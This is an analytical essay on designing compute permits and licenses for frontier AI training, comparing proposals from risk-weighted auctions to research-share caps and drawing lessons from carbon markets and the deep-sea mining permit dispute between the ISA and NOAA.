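Apart from the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill, nothing before Congress would limit how much frontier training takes place. Researchers have proposed several ways to do so. Some would fix a total and let companies trade shares of it, while others would use charges or rewards. The proposals limit different things, and only the risk-weighted permits set a total limit on training runs.

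| Proposal | What it limits | Who gets the permits first |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted compute permits | Computing power for high-stakes training runs | Buyers at auction |
| AI cap-and-trade | Power used to run finished models | Companies already running them, free |
| Compliance contest | No total; sets a standard for release | Every developer that meets the standard |
| Plan A permits | New chips and robots | The highest bidders |
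| Research limit | Share of a company's computing power spent on improving AI | No permits; each company keeps a share of its own |

### Permits weighted by risk

In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes applying the European carbon market's method to training. A regulator would decide which training runs count as high-stakes, using compute thresholds and other signs of capability. It would cap the total computing power for those runs over a given period and auction permits, which developers could trade. Computing power suits such a system because cloud companies already meter and bill for it.

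The number of permits needed for the same run would vary by developer. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and the regulator would turn their findings into a multiplier. Christoph doesn't suggest values for it, but suppose two companies each plan a run of 100 units, and the one with better safeguards gets a multiplier of 0.8 while the other gets 1.5.

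| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 100 units | 100 units |
| Multiplier | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Permits needed | 80 | 150 |
| Cost at $1 million a permit | $80 million | $150 million |

Company B would save $70 million by matching A's safeguards, so it has a reason to adopt them if they cost less than that. The incentive depends on the price of permits, and at $100,000 each, B would save only $7 million. Europe had this problem at first, when regulators issued too many carbon permits and the price crashed. Christoph notes that they later tightened the cap and that the emissions it covers have fallen by about 47 percent, although other climate policies also contributed.

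The multiplier also affects how much training the cap allows. With 230 permits, A and B can both train, using 200 units between them. If B lowers its multiplier to 0.8, the two companies need only 160 permits. The remaining 70 would cover another 87.5 units of training at the same multiplier. This is reasonable if B's training has become about half as dangerous per unit. If the evaluators were too generous, the system would allow more training without making any of it safer.

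The system depends on the evaluators. Christoph points to bank regulation, which requires banks to hold more capital against riskier assets, as proof that risk weights can work. But before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could hold highly rated mortgage securities with very little capital behind them, and many of those ratings were badly wrong. AI evaluators would have a harder job than the rating agencies did, because a developer needs its permits before there is a model to evaluate.

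A regulator could set a provisional multiplier and correct it after testing the finished model. If developer B trained at a multiplier of 0.8 and the test results then justified 1.5, B would owe another 70 permits. This would discourage developers from exaggerating their safeguards, but any model found to be dangerous would already exist.

### Permits that reward efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, also start from carbon markets, but their goal is efficiency. They want AI companies to use less energy, and they want academics and smaller companies to be able to compete. Their cap covers only inference, the running of a finished model for users. They rejected a cap on all computing for AI development as harsh, unrealistic and bad for research.

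In their model, a company chooses how much computing power x to use for inference in a year. It tries to maximize

u = −1/x^k − ax.

The term 1/x^k stands for the model's errors, which fall as the company uses more computing power, x, and k sets how quickly they fall. Each unit of computing power costs a. The company's best choice is x = (k/a)^(1/(k+1)). If k is 1 and a is 0.01, the company uses 10 units.

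Under cap-and-trade, the company receives free permits that cover F units and can trade them at a price b. If y is the amount it sells, or buys when y is negative, it now maximizes

u = −1/x^k − ax + by, where x + y can be no more than F.

Each unit now costs a + b, because a company that uses a permit gives up its sale price, b, as with Europe's free carbon allowances. The best choice becomes x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k+1)). If b is also 0.01, the company cuts its use from 10 units to about 7.1. With free permits for 10 units, it sells the other 2.9 and ends up better off than without the system. With free permits for fewer than about 8.3 units, it would end up worse off, but it would still use 7.1. In this model, the number of free permits affects a company's profit but not its behavior.

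The model leaves out a lot, including revenue from customers, who are the main reason companies run inference. Bornstein and Bedi also take the permit price as given, whereas in a real market it would depend on how many permits the government issued.

The more serious problem is how companies would get their permits. Bornstein and Bedi would multiply the amount of computing a company already does by a benchmark for the energy each unit should need, and then by an adjustment factor that the government could lower for reasons such as monopolistic conduct. Suppose a company exactly meets the benchmark and its adjustment factor is 1. An extra unit of computing uses up one permit this year, but it also raises the company's recorded output, which earns it another permit later. These effects largely cancel out, so the company has little reason to cut back. A company that needs only 0.8 permits per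 unit would gain by expanding. The proof doesn't account for this because it treats the company's permit allocation, F, as fixed.

China's carbon market ties permits to output in a similar way. *China's carbon market may reward cleaner plants while increasing output* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of the market's first years by the economists Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond. They estimate that the more efficient coal plants raised their generation and emissions by about 5 percent relative to the less efficient ones. This suggests that output-based permits encourage efficient producers to grow. It doesn't show that total emissions rose, since the efficient plants may have replaced dirtier ones.

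Small companies would probably not gain much. They would receive few free permits because they do little computing, and some of the most efficient operators are very large. Google, for instance, has cut its emissions per prompt by a factor of more than 30. A small company that rented older chips might therefore buy permits from Google.

The proposal could even reduce safety. Companies would need permits to serve customers but not to train models, so they would have some reason to move chips from serving to training. A government could apply the same mechanism to training, but rewarding efficiency there would encourage developers to get more capable models out of the same computing power. Bornstein and Bedi cite DeepSeek as a success because American export controls pushed it to find more efficient methods that kept it close to the frontier.

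### A contest to exceed the standard

A qualification license gives a developer no reason to exceed the standard. *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes an all-pay auction to address this, in which every bidder pays its bid whether or not it wins. A company's bid is the money it spends making its model comply, which it can't recover.

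The regulator announces a minimum standard, a deadline for submitting models and a date on which all approved models may be released. It rejects any model below the standard and pairs the rest at random. The developer of the more compliant model in each pair earns a reward, such as a tax credit or faster approval. The other developer gets no reward but can still release its model.

If p is the cost of just meeting the standard, a company spends exactly p when there is no reward. With the contest, its best bid is

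p + vF(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz,

where v is the value it places on the reward and F(v) is the share of rivals that value it less, which is also its chance of winning.

Suppose meeting the standard costs $50 million, and companies value the reward at anywhere from $0 to $50 million, with every value equally likely. A company that values it at $40 million has an 80 percent chance of winning, so the reward's expected value to that company is $32 million. By the formula, the company should spend $16 million beyond the minimum, which leaves an expected gain of $16 million. The average company spends about $8 million extra, or 17 percent more than the minimum.

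The contest can also bring in more companies. If the company expected to earn only $40 million from releasing its model, it would not spend $50 million to meet the standard. The expected gain of $16 million from the contest would bring the total to $56 million, so the company would take part.

Bornstein and colleagues report that the contest raises spending on compliance by up to 20 percent and participation by up to 15 percent compared with a minimum standard alone. These figures depend on assumptions about how much companies value release and the reward. One version of the calculations treats all values as equally likely, and another assumes most fall near the middle. A simulation with 100,000 trials confirmed that companies do worse when they depart from the formula, but it used the same assumed values.

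Their only test with real AI models used image classifiers that predicted people's gender from photographs. As the share of training images from the minority racial group rose from 5 to 50 percent, a measure of unequal errors between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. This supports the assumption that better compliance costs more, since companies have to pay for extra data. The test provides very little evidence about how a frontier developer would respond to a contest.

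The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the minimum standard, because only the contest offers a reward. Paying the same money to every company that met the standard would attract more companies too, but would not encourage them to exceed it.

The shared release date may be the most useful part of the design for discouraging a race. A company that finishes a month before the deadline gains nothing over one that finishes the day before, so both can use the time for testing. Rewarding companies with faster approval would undo this, because the prize would be an earlier release. A financial reward would avoid the problem, but it would have to be very large. Bornstein and colleagues give a $10,000 tax credit as one example, while they imagine Google valuing the release of a new model at $3 billion.

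A contest also needs a reliable score. Bornstein and colleagues assume that a single number can represent compliance and that developers and the regulator test models on similar data. Developers competing for a large reward would learn to do well on the tests, and the tests might miss a danger that nobody had seen before. Larger companies would also tend to win because the companies that value a reward most spend the most to get it. Like any release license, the contest would come too late to address the risks of training a model or using it internally.

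### Selling permits to build hardware

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends an international agreement called Plan A that would delay superintelligence until 2040. In its scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. Governments confine AI-run industry to special economic zones and limit the growth of robots and computing power to a factor of four a year. Within that limit, they auction permits to build robots or computing hardware, which buyers can trade freely. Everyone receives a share of the revenue as a "Citizen's Dividend."

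Growth by a factor of four a year would still multiply the total about a thousandfold in five years, but demand in the scenario grows even faster. By 2032 the United States has a cap of 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a permit for one robot costs about $200,000.

Economically, permits work much like a tax. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, treat them as equivalent to a tax on robots and computing hardware whose proceeds go to everyone as a basic income. They think permits would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax, because companies would have to buy them before building anything. They also point out that a small group would still own the hardware, even though the public shared the proceeds.

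Hardware permits are an incomplete substitute for training licenses because they don't control whether a company uses its chips to answer customers' questions or to train a dangerous model. Plan A relies on other measures to control how chips are used, including the publication of all AI research and close monitoring.

Selling to the highest bidder can also keep newcomers out. Suppose a newcomer expects to earn $100 million by using a block of permits. An established company has no use for them but would lose $150 million in profit if the newcomer entered the market. The company would outbid the newcomer and leave the permits idle. The $150 million is the permits' foreclosure value, the most an established company would pay just to keep a rival from having them.

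This would be difficult in the market that Plan A describes, because an incumbent would have to buy up permits for millions of chips and would drive up the price of its own permits. It would be much easier in a market for frontier training permits, where there might be fewer than ten serious buyers.

### Limiting research and leaving customers alone

Some members of the same group have proposed a simpler limit that American companies could adopt much sooner. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) would cap the share of a company's computing power that it can use to make AI more capable. The company could use the rest to serve customers or do safety research.

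| Use of computing power | Without the limit | With the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Making AI more capable | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

To apply the limit, a company would log every job on its chips, classify it and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. The capabilities category would include running experiments to improve algorithms, preparing training data, training models, and using AI to help with any of these.

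Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research, by about a year. They call this a rough estimate and think a year would most likely be too short to prevent a disaster. Governments would have to use that year to agree on something more durable.

A delay of a year seems about right for a cap of this kind. Growiec and colleagues cite an Epoch AI figure that the computing power devoted to frontier models doubles every six months. At that rate, a company that cut research from 66 to 15 percent of its computing power would at first do less than a quarter as much research, but would return to its original amount in about 13 months. In Gan's model, laboratories that spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research take ten months longer than those that spend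 50 percent, but that model also draws on an AI Futures Project scenario.

By the same arithmetic, a fixed share can't hold back research for long, because the cap would have to keep falling as companies bought more chips.

The limit would suit established companies better than newcomers. A company with many customers could move chips from research to sales and earn money from them. A newcomer with nothing to sell yet might have to rent out most of its chips or leave them idle. A law could avoid this by covering only companies at the frontier. Dean and Larsen (2026) also discuss this option in a longer version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*.

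Classifying the work would be difficult too. Larsen and Dean count any research that makes AI more capable, even if it also makes it safer, but they admit they can't define the category precisely. They also concede their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under pressure would look for loopholes. With extra checks, they think auditors could limit the error to about 6 percent. An error of 6 percentage points would matter under a 15 percent cap.

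Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, avoid some of the problem by setting minimums instead. For example, a company would have to use at least 70 percent of its computing power for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety work that it published in full, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. Auditors would check whether the company had published its code and results, and would not need to judge whether a project was really about safety. A company could disguise capability research as safety work, but publishing it would give rivals the results for free.

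### When does a price work better than a cap?

A regulator can limit how much computing power developers use or charge them for it. If the regulator knew exactly what computing power was worth to developers, a tax set at the price permits sold for under a cap would have the same result as the cap. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman asked which method works better when the regulator has to guess that value.

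Suppose the regulator expects one more unit of training compute to be worth 100 − q to developers, where q is the amount already in use. The true value is equally likely to be 120 − q or 80 − q. The regulator can cap use at 60 units or tax each unit at 40, and either policy would lead developers to use 60 units if its estimate were right. With the cap, developers use 60 units in either case. With the tax, they use 80 units when demand is high and 40 when it is low. The table compares both methods with the ideal amount, at which the last unit is worth as much as the harm it does.

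| Harm from training | Ideal amount, high and low demand | Loss under the cap | Loss under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 for every unit | 80 and 40 | 200 | 0 |
| None for the first 40 units, then 2 more for each extra unit | 67 and 53 | 67 | 267 |
| 60 for every unit when demand is high, 20 when it is low | 60 and 60 | 0 | 200 |

When every unit does the same harm, the tax works perfectly because it charges developers for exactly the harm they cause. When harm rises steeply, the tax does badly, since a wrong guess about demand lets developers go well into the dangerous range. Weitzman's formula for the advantage of the tax is

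σ²(c − h)/(2c²).

Here c is how fast the value of another unit falls as developers use more, h is how fast the harm from another unit rises, and σ² is the variance of the regulator's error. The tax is better if c is larger than h, and the cap is better if h is larger.

A tax suits harms like carbon emissions from data centers, where each additional ton does about as much damage as the last. The danger from frontier training probably rises more steeply. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, for example, the risk of disaster is zero until capabilities get ahead of safety research.

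The case in which harm and demand rise together also seems realistic for AI. If models became much better at AI research, developers would want a lot more computing power just as using it became more dangerous. A tax set beforehand would let them expand, while a cap would not. So a cap looks like the better way to limit dangerous training, if the regulator can set it at roughly the right level.

Under a cap, small developers can't predict what permits will cost. In the example, the price is 60 when demand is high and 20 when it is low. A tax would stay at 40.

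Most existing pricing proposals have other aims. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) want governments to add a surcharge when companies sell the use of AI models, mainly to protect tax revenue and living standards as AI replaces workers. Like a cap on inference, this would make selling AI more expensive without charging for training.

A refundable deposit would be closer to a price on danger. Bornstein and Bedi mention a system in which a developer pays money in advance and gets it back with interest if its model causes no safety problems for a set period. The government would already hold the money, so it would not have to collect damages from a bankrupt company. But most newcomers could not afford a deposit large enough to worry a leading developer, and even a deposit of that size would be small compared with the cost of a catastrophe.

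### Compute is a poor measure of danger

All the compute limits rest on the assumption that less computing power means less danger. Christoph concedes that compute is not the same as harm, and Lifland and colleagues call their own compute rules imperfect proxies for risk. A large training run by a careful developer may be safer than a smaller one by a careless developer. The same amount of compute will also produce a more capable model in a few years, as researchers find better methods, so a cap would have to fall over time to keep capabilities constant.

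Compute limits can also discourage safer methods that make training less efficient. For instance, a developer might require its models to reason in language people can read, even if another form of reasoning would get better results from the same chips. A compute cap would make it harder for the developer to make up the difference by using more compute.

Christoph's multiplier would help, but it might not offset a large increase in computing power. With the values used earlier, a run of 100 units by a careless method needs 150 permits. A safer method with a multiplier of 0.8 would need fewer permits only if it used less than 187.5 units. A method that was far safer but used ten times as much computing power would need 800 permits at the same multiplier. To make it competitive, evaluators would have to set its multiplier at 0.15 or below.

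Lifland and colleagues suggest two ways to rely less on compute. One is to measure what frontier models can do, partly with private tests that developers can't prepare for, and adjust the compute rules to match. The other is to limit the models that companies use in AI research. A company might have to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier, which is much stricter than the 60-to-90-day wait Amodei suggests.

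Their preferred system would limit risk directly. Outside assessors would estimate the risk each company creates, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. Companies would then have a reason to agree on safer methods, even if these took ten times as much computing power, and could move faster whenever they had strong evidence that doing so was safe.

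The example figure of a 1 percent risk per month is much less cautious than it sounds, because it adds up to about 11 percent over a year. Assessors would also have trouble telling a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such subjective judgments make the system less robust to government malice or incompetence. They would start with compute rules, which auditors can check, and add the limit on risk once there were enough competent assessors to apply it.

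## What happens when some players stay outside the permit system?

A government can require training permits only from companies within its jurisdiction. Deep-sea mining shows what can happen when companies have somewhere else to apply. The International Seabed Authority has been granting rights to explore the Pacific seabed since 2001, and since 2025 the United States has been taking applications for some of the same areas.

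The companies want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps of rock that contain manganese, nickel, cobalt and copper. Vast quantities lie in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of deep Pacific seabed between Hawaii and Mexico that belongs to no country.

### Contracts in order of application

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the International Seabed Authority controls mining outside national waters for the convention's members. Member governments and the companies they sponsor can apply to explore an area. The Authority's experts must examine applications in the order they arrive and check each applicant's finances, technical ability and record, so the system is first come, first served among applicants who qualify.

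The International Seabed Authority's *Status of contracts for exploration and related matters* (2026) lists 31 exploration contracts in force at the end of January 2026, 19 of them for nodules. China sponsors five, more than any other country. The holders of six contracts dating from 2001 have extended them twice and asked for a third extension. None of the 31 has led to commercial mining, because the authority hasn't finished its mining rules.

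Contractors must give up part of their area over time and agree on a new work program every five years, but an idle contractor can keep its contract for a long time. Marawa, a company sponsored by Kiribati, parted with its engineering partner in early 2025 and asked to suspend its obligations until it found another. A year later, it still had no partner but had kept its contract.

The authority also tries to reserve mining areas for latecomers. As the International Seabed Authority (2024) explains, a developed country that wants nodules must propose an area big enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated value and hand over its survey data. The authority gives the applicant one part and reserves the other for developing countries or its own mining enterprise. Because the applicant doesn't know which part it will get, it has little reason to make one part worse than the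 other. Latecomers also get survey data that the applicant paid for.

Seven contractors hold about 500,000 square kilometers of this reserved seabed. Nauru and Tonga sponsor two of them, but both belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm. Another is China Minmetals, a large state-owned company that qualifies because China counts as a developing country. The reserve brought in new sponsors, but as with DISH's small partners in the spectrum auction, some of the companies behind the applications were not the newcomers the rule was meant to help.

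### A second queue in Washington

The United States never joined the convention. A 1980 law lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license American companies to explore the international seabed and issue them permits to mine it. The law gives priority to whoever first files an application that substantially meets the requirements. Applicants choose the size and location of their area, and NOAA must accept the choice unless the area makes no sense as a mine or mining there would do serious environmental harm that reasonable restrictions couldn't prevent. Applicants must also show they have the money and technology, and antitrust officials can recommend a refusal. The application fee covers only NOAA's administrative costs.

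This is a permit system in form, but it works much like claim staking, since filing secures a place. It also reserves nothing for latecomers.

For decades hardly anyone used NOAA's licensing system for seabed mining. The agency issued four exploration licenses in 1984, but holders surrendered two of them and it never issued a mining permit (Environmental Law Institute, 2026). Lockheed Martin holds the other two licenses. According to CSIS's *Between Rocks and a Hard Place*, the company has shown little interest in them and sold its seabed mining subsidiary in 2023.

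ASIL Insights (2025) points out that the law was originally part of an arrangement in which several countries outside the convention recognized one another's seabed licenses. Most of those countries, though not the United States, joined the convention after a 1994 agreement changed the mining terms they disliked. Staying outside had won them better terms.

On April 24, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up seabed licensing. According to ASIL Insights, the order's paragraphs on international waters appear to have followed lobbying by The Metals Company, whose American subsidiary applied soon afterward. Companies used to need an exploration license before they could apply to mine, but NOAA's *Deep Seabed Mining* (January 2026) lets them apply for both at once. NOAA reasoned that companies now know much more about the seabed, partly from work done under other legal systems. The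 Metals Company's subsidiaries, for example, collected samples across the eastern part of the zone from 2013 to 2022, while holding international contracts. The American route is cheaper and quicker partly because companies had already done much of the exploring under the international one.

### What each authority had granted by December 2026

| Authority | Exploration rights | Mining rights |
|---|---|---|
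| International Seabed Authority | 31 contracts (January 2026) | None, and no applications |
| NOAA, for international waters | Two licenses, both from 1984 | None, but The Metals Company has applied |
| Interior Department, for US waters | First leases in November 2026 | None |

The Metals Company is furthest along. JD Supra's *Deep sea mining in 2026* (2026) reports that on March 9 NOAA found its combined application in substantial compliance, the standard that determines priority. The application covers about 65,000 square kilometers and overlaps the international contract areas of the company's own subsidiaries. In May NOAA certified a separate exploration application from the company. Oceanographic's *Deep sea mining* notes that certification moves an application to environmental review but doesn't grant a license. Conservation groups sued over the certification in September, arguing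 that NOAA had withheld relevant documents from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

In July, NOAA's *Deep Seabed Hard Minerals Mining* still listed only Lockheed Martin's licenses. In November, The Metals Company said it expected a decision on its exploration license and mining permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13 percent that morning (Marine Technology News, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month*, 2026). NOAA had not announced a decision by early December.

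Other companies have followed. Northey (2026), in *'Dot-com boom'?*, counted eight seeking American permits for national or international waters in May. On December 4 Deep Sea Minerals Corp. (2026) announced that NOAA had found its exploration application fully compliant. By October, companies had applied for or obtained American rights to about half as much seabed as the international authority had designated for mining activity in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. According to The Maritime Executive's *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, they filed most of the applications within about 18 months, while the authority had taken 25 years to designate its areas. Some of the American applications overlap, and some cover seabed that the authority has reserved for developing countries.

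The Interior Department's leases are separate because they cover waters under American control. In *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, Tomassoni (2026) reports that a company bid $6 million for access to 31.5 million acres, or about 19 cents an acre.

### Why waiting became less attractive

Suppose a company has an international contract for a site that will be worth $100 million if the company waits for the mining rules. Claiming the site under American law is worth only $60 million, because other countries would dispute the title and some buyers would avoid the metal. If nobody else could claim the site that way, the company would wait. But if it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a rival will file first and take the nodules, waiting is worth $50 million. The company is better off filing whenever that chance is above 40 percent.

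This assumes that the company would lose its international contract if it filed in Washington. If it can file and still keep the contract, even a small chance of losing the site is enough reason to file.

So far The Metals Company has kept its international contracts while applying for a permit elsewhere. The international authority opened an inquiry in July 2025 into whether the company was breaking those contracts. Two of its subsidiaries challenged the inquiry before an international tribunal, which ruled in July 2026 that it could continue if the authority respected their right to a fair process. That same month, the authority's council extended the Nauru subsidiary's contract by five years after finding that it met the criteria for renewal (Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) describes the dispute). The authority may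 still punish the company, but other contractors have seen it apply elsewhere and keep its contracts.

The authority's slowness has also driven companies away. It began writing its mining rules in 2014, and Mongabay reports that negotiations will resume in March 2027. The Star's *Race to the bottom?* (2025) describes growing frustration in the industry, which led some companies to side with Washington. Delay suits some members. IISD's *Complexity and controversy dominate talks on deep seabed exploitation rules* reports that 46 countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause. But a pause without an end date gives companies a strong reason to look for another authority.

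So far companies have rushed to apply, but none has started mining commercially. If both authorities grant rights to the same site, neither right will protect its holder from the other. The permits will then have brought back the race they were supposed to prevent, because the company that gets its machines to the seabed first may have the best claim in practice.

### Would limits on American AI hand China the lead?

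The United States is outside the seabed permit system, while China belongs to it. Opponents of AI licensing fear the reverse, with American developers waiting for permits while Chinese developers keep training models.

A Chinese training run doesn't prevent an American one, whereas only one company can take the nodules from a site. But a developer that waits could lose its lead. If the American lead is no more than the six to twelve months Amodei estimates, it would be gone after a year in which American developers made no progress and Chinese developers kept up their full pace. This is a serious objection to a long pause by one country, but a much weaker one to a delay of a few weeks.

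It also assumes that followers can keep their pace without the leader. Followers can learn from the leader by studying its released models and by training their own models on a better model's answers, a method called distillation. If American developers are nine months ahead and a law halves their speed for a year, how much of that lead they lose depends on how much of the followers' progress comes from them.

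| Share of followers' progress that depends on the leader | Followers' progress in the year | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 3 months |
| Half | 9 months | 6 months |
| All | 6 months | 9 months |

The share of followers' progress that comes from copying leaders is hard to estimate. It probably falls as followers catch up and have less to copy, so this dependence is a better reason to expect the gap to shrink than to expect it never to close. Followers also learn more from models they can use than from models a company keeps to itself. A rule that delayed releases without slowing training could therefore lengthen the American lead.

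The incentives of developers outside the permit system also matter, because in Gan's model most of the danger remains when only one laboratory slows down. A law that bound every American developer would cover more of the frontier than one company's restraint does, but those developers would still face pressure from abroad.

Security may protect a lead better than speed does. If a rival steals a model's weights, a nine-month lead disappears at once. A license that required much stronger security could therefore leave American developers further ahead even if it slowed them down.

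### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models weaken a permit system even when everyone obeys the law. A developer in a country without permits can publish a model's weights for people everywhere to run or modify. A government can stop its own developers from publishing and restrict the sale of a foreign model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

This objection, like Narayanan and Kapoor's point about falling costs, is more serious for permits meant to block a dangerous ability permanently than for permits meant to delay it. A delay can still work while open models trail the frontier, because holding back the frontier also gives open-model developers less to learn from.

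A ban on publishing weights would also have drawbacks, because open models let newcomers build products without paying a leading developer and help keep prices down. Restricting only models that show dangerous abilities in tests would make more sense, though regulators would again depend on those tests being good.

### Chips as a condition of membership

The Metals Company could leave the international permit system because it needed little from the authority except legal recognition. A ship can reach the nodules whoever grants the permit. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, need huge numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make. Belfield compares the chip supply chain with the trade in nuclear equipment. Each of the nuclear goods under international control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

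Belfield would use this dependence to bring countries into a common system. An international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier AI, and only certified countries could import the most advanced chips. Suppliers would register every chip under an identity number, and inspectors would track chips from owner to owner and carry out random audits. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, so that members gained something as well as accepting restrictions.

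Some governments might try to attract AI developers by offering weaker rules. If a country's access to chips depended on requiring licenses for training, one that allowed unlicensed training would lose the chips that made it attractive. Without such a condition, an AI company could use subsidiaries in several countries to choose among their rules, as The Metals Company did.

The threat of being denied chips would weaken over time. A country that can't buy chips has a strong reason to make its own, and export controls have already pushed DeepSeek toward more efficient methods. Chips that a country already owns would also keep working. If the United States ran certification, other governments would be hard to persuade to accept it, because they would suspect it of protecting American companies. The United States might not qualify for certification itself now, since its federal review is voluntary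 and its standards are secret.

### Training spread over many sites

Controls on computing power are easiest to enforce when developers train in large data centers, which use too much electricity and space to hide. Belfield acknowledged in 2024 that advances in distributed training, which splits a training run across separate sites, would weaken the case for these controls.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that distributed training is now a real problem for compute governance. Rahman, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated a well-funded developer trying to avoid the strictest rules that researchers have proposed. The simulation indicates that such a developer could exceed several existing or proposed compute thresholds without a single large cluster, so a regulator that looked only for large data centers could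 miss the training run.

The cost of distributed training rises steeply with the size of the run, and much of the computing power is wasted. Distributed training is therefore a bigger threat to a strict, low threshold than to one near the frontier. A developer that trained this way would probably produce a model well behind the best, so permits could still slow the leaders. However, Rahman extrapolates from smaller published experiments, and better methods could reduce the waste.

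Rather than abandoning compute rules, Rahman proposes registering clusters by their memory as well as their computing power, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts and encouraging whistleblowers. Most of these measures, like export controls, depend on knowing who has the chips. But registration would extend to much smaller computing facilities, including many whose owners have no interest in frontier AI.

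### What an agreement or export control would have to cover

| Way around the permits | What the rules would have to cover |
|---|---|
| Training in a country with weaker rules | All of a company's affiliates, wherever they train |
| Buying chips through a third country | Resale, with a record of who holds each chip |
| Renting chips abroad | Large cloud computing jobs for foreign customers |
| Dividing a run among many sites | Smaller clusters, and their memory as well as their computing power |
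| Copying a finished model | Theft, large-scale distillation and the publication of dangerous weights |

An export control can cover resale and rental, and the United States and its allies could adopt one without China's consent. It would slow outsiders but give them no reason to be careful with the chips they had. An agreement with China could set safety conditions for both sides. Each side would need a way to check the other's progress, because hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

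Countries behind the leader would also need a reason to sign. An agreement that froze everyone's computing power would preserve the American lead and give China little except a lower risk of catastrophe. The seabed authority addressed a similar problem by reserving areas for countries that couldn't yet mine. An AI agreement might let followers' limits rise toward the leader's over time.

Finally, a developer that left the permit system would have to face heavier consequences than The Metals Company has. A developer that trained outside the agreement should lose its permits and its supply of new chips while it did so. Governments would have to agree on these penalties in advance, because a developer can finish a training run in months, and the seabed authority's inquiry had already lasted a year when its council renewed the contract.

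## Which license design would discourage unsafe racing without protecting incumbents?

Even if its permit system covered every developer, a government would have to decide who could train frontier models and on what terms. Letting newcomers in would avoid protecting incumbents, but it may also make the race worse. In Gan's model, a laboratory requires a 5.0 percent cut in total hazard to accept another month's delay when two laboratories are racing, 8.3 percent when there are three, and 10.6 percent when there are four.

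### Six designs compared

| Design | Racing for the permit | Racing after it | Speculation | Entry | Administrative burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-come slots | Heavy | Depends on the permit's terms, but the holders are the fastest companies | Heavy if holders can resell | Only for the fastest | Light |
| Grandfathered permits | Heavy until officials fix the base year | Depends on terms | Holders can sell or sit on what they got free | By buying from a rival | Light, apart from disputes over past use |
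| Open auction | Little | Depends on terms, but debts may add pressure | Moderate | Open to the rich, unless incumbents pay to exclude them | Moderate |
| Lottery among qualified applicants | Little, but many duplicate applications | Depends on terms | Heavy if holders can resell | Good odds for anyone who qualifies | Moderate |
| Uncapped qualification license | Little | Continues above a minimum standard of safety | None | Open to anyone who passes | Heavy |
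| Capped permit with a qualification test and an entrant reserve | Little, if applications close on a common date | Depends on terms | Moderate | At least one place for a newcomer | Heaviest |

How fast permit holders train AI models depends mainly on what the permit allows, and little on how the government chose them. Alaska's crab boats, for example, raced under licenses that set no individual catch limits. Any of the five capped designs could at least give each holder a fixed allowance of training compute.

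Administrative burden should matter less in licensing AI than it did in other industries. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, count five to ten American companies at the frontier, and Belfield expects each such company to manage only one or two frontier runs a year. That implies 5 to 20 applications a year, whereas the cellular lotteries drew nearly 400,000. A regulator could spend months of expert time on each one. First come and grandfathering are easy to administer, but with so few applicants that is a weak reason to choose them.

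### An invented example with three permits

Suppose a government offers three permits. In this invented example, a permit is worth $10 billion to company A, $8 billion to company B and $6 billion to company C, all of which already build frontier models, and $7 billion to a newcomer. If the newcomer entered the market, C would have to cut its prices, which would cost C $2 billion and save its customers the same amount. A and B would lose nothing.

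In an open auction, the price rises until only three bidders remain. C will pay up to 8, which is 6 for the use of the permit and 2 to keep the newcomer out. The newcomer drops out at 7, so A, B and C win and pay 7 each. C pays 1 more than it will earn from the permit, but it would have lost 2 if the newcomer had won. The permits are worth 24 in use, but would have been worth 25 if the newcomer had taken C's place.

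The government might not notice anything wrong, because it collects 21. If C had ignored the threat from the newcomer and dropped out at 6, the government would have collected only 18.

This exclusion is wasteful because C's customers would have gained what C lost. If 2 of the newcomer's 7 were taken from C without any benefit to customers, the newcomer would add only 5 to the economy and C would be the better holder. A regulator would therefore need to know where a newcomer's profits were likely to come from before treating a high bid by an incumbent as a problem.

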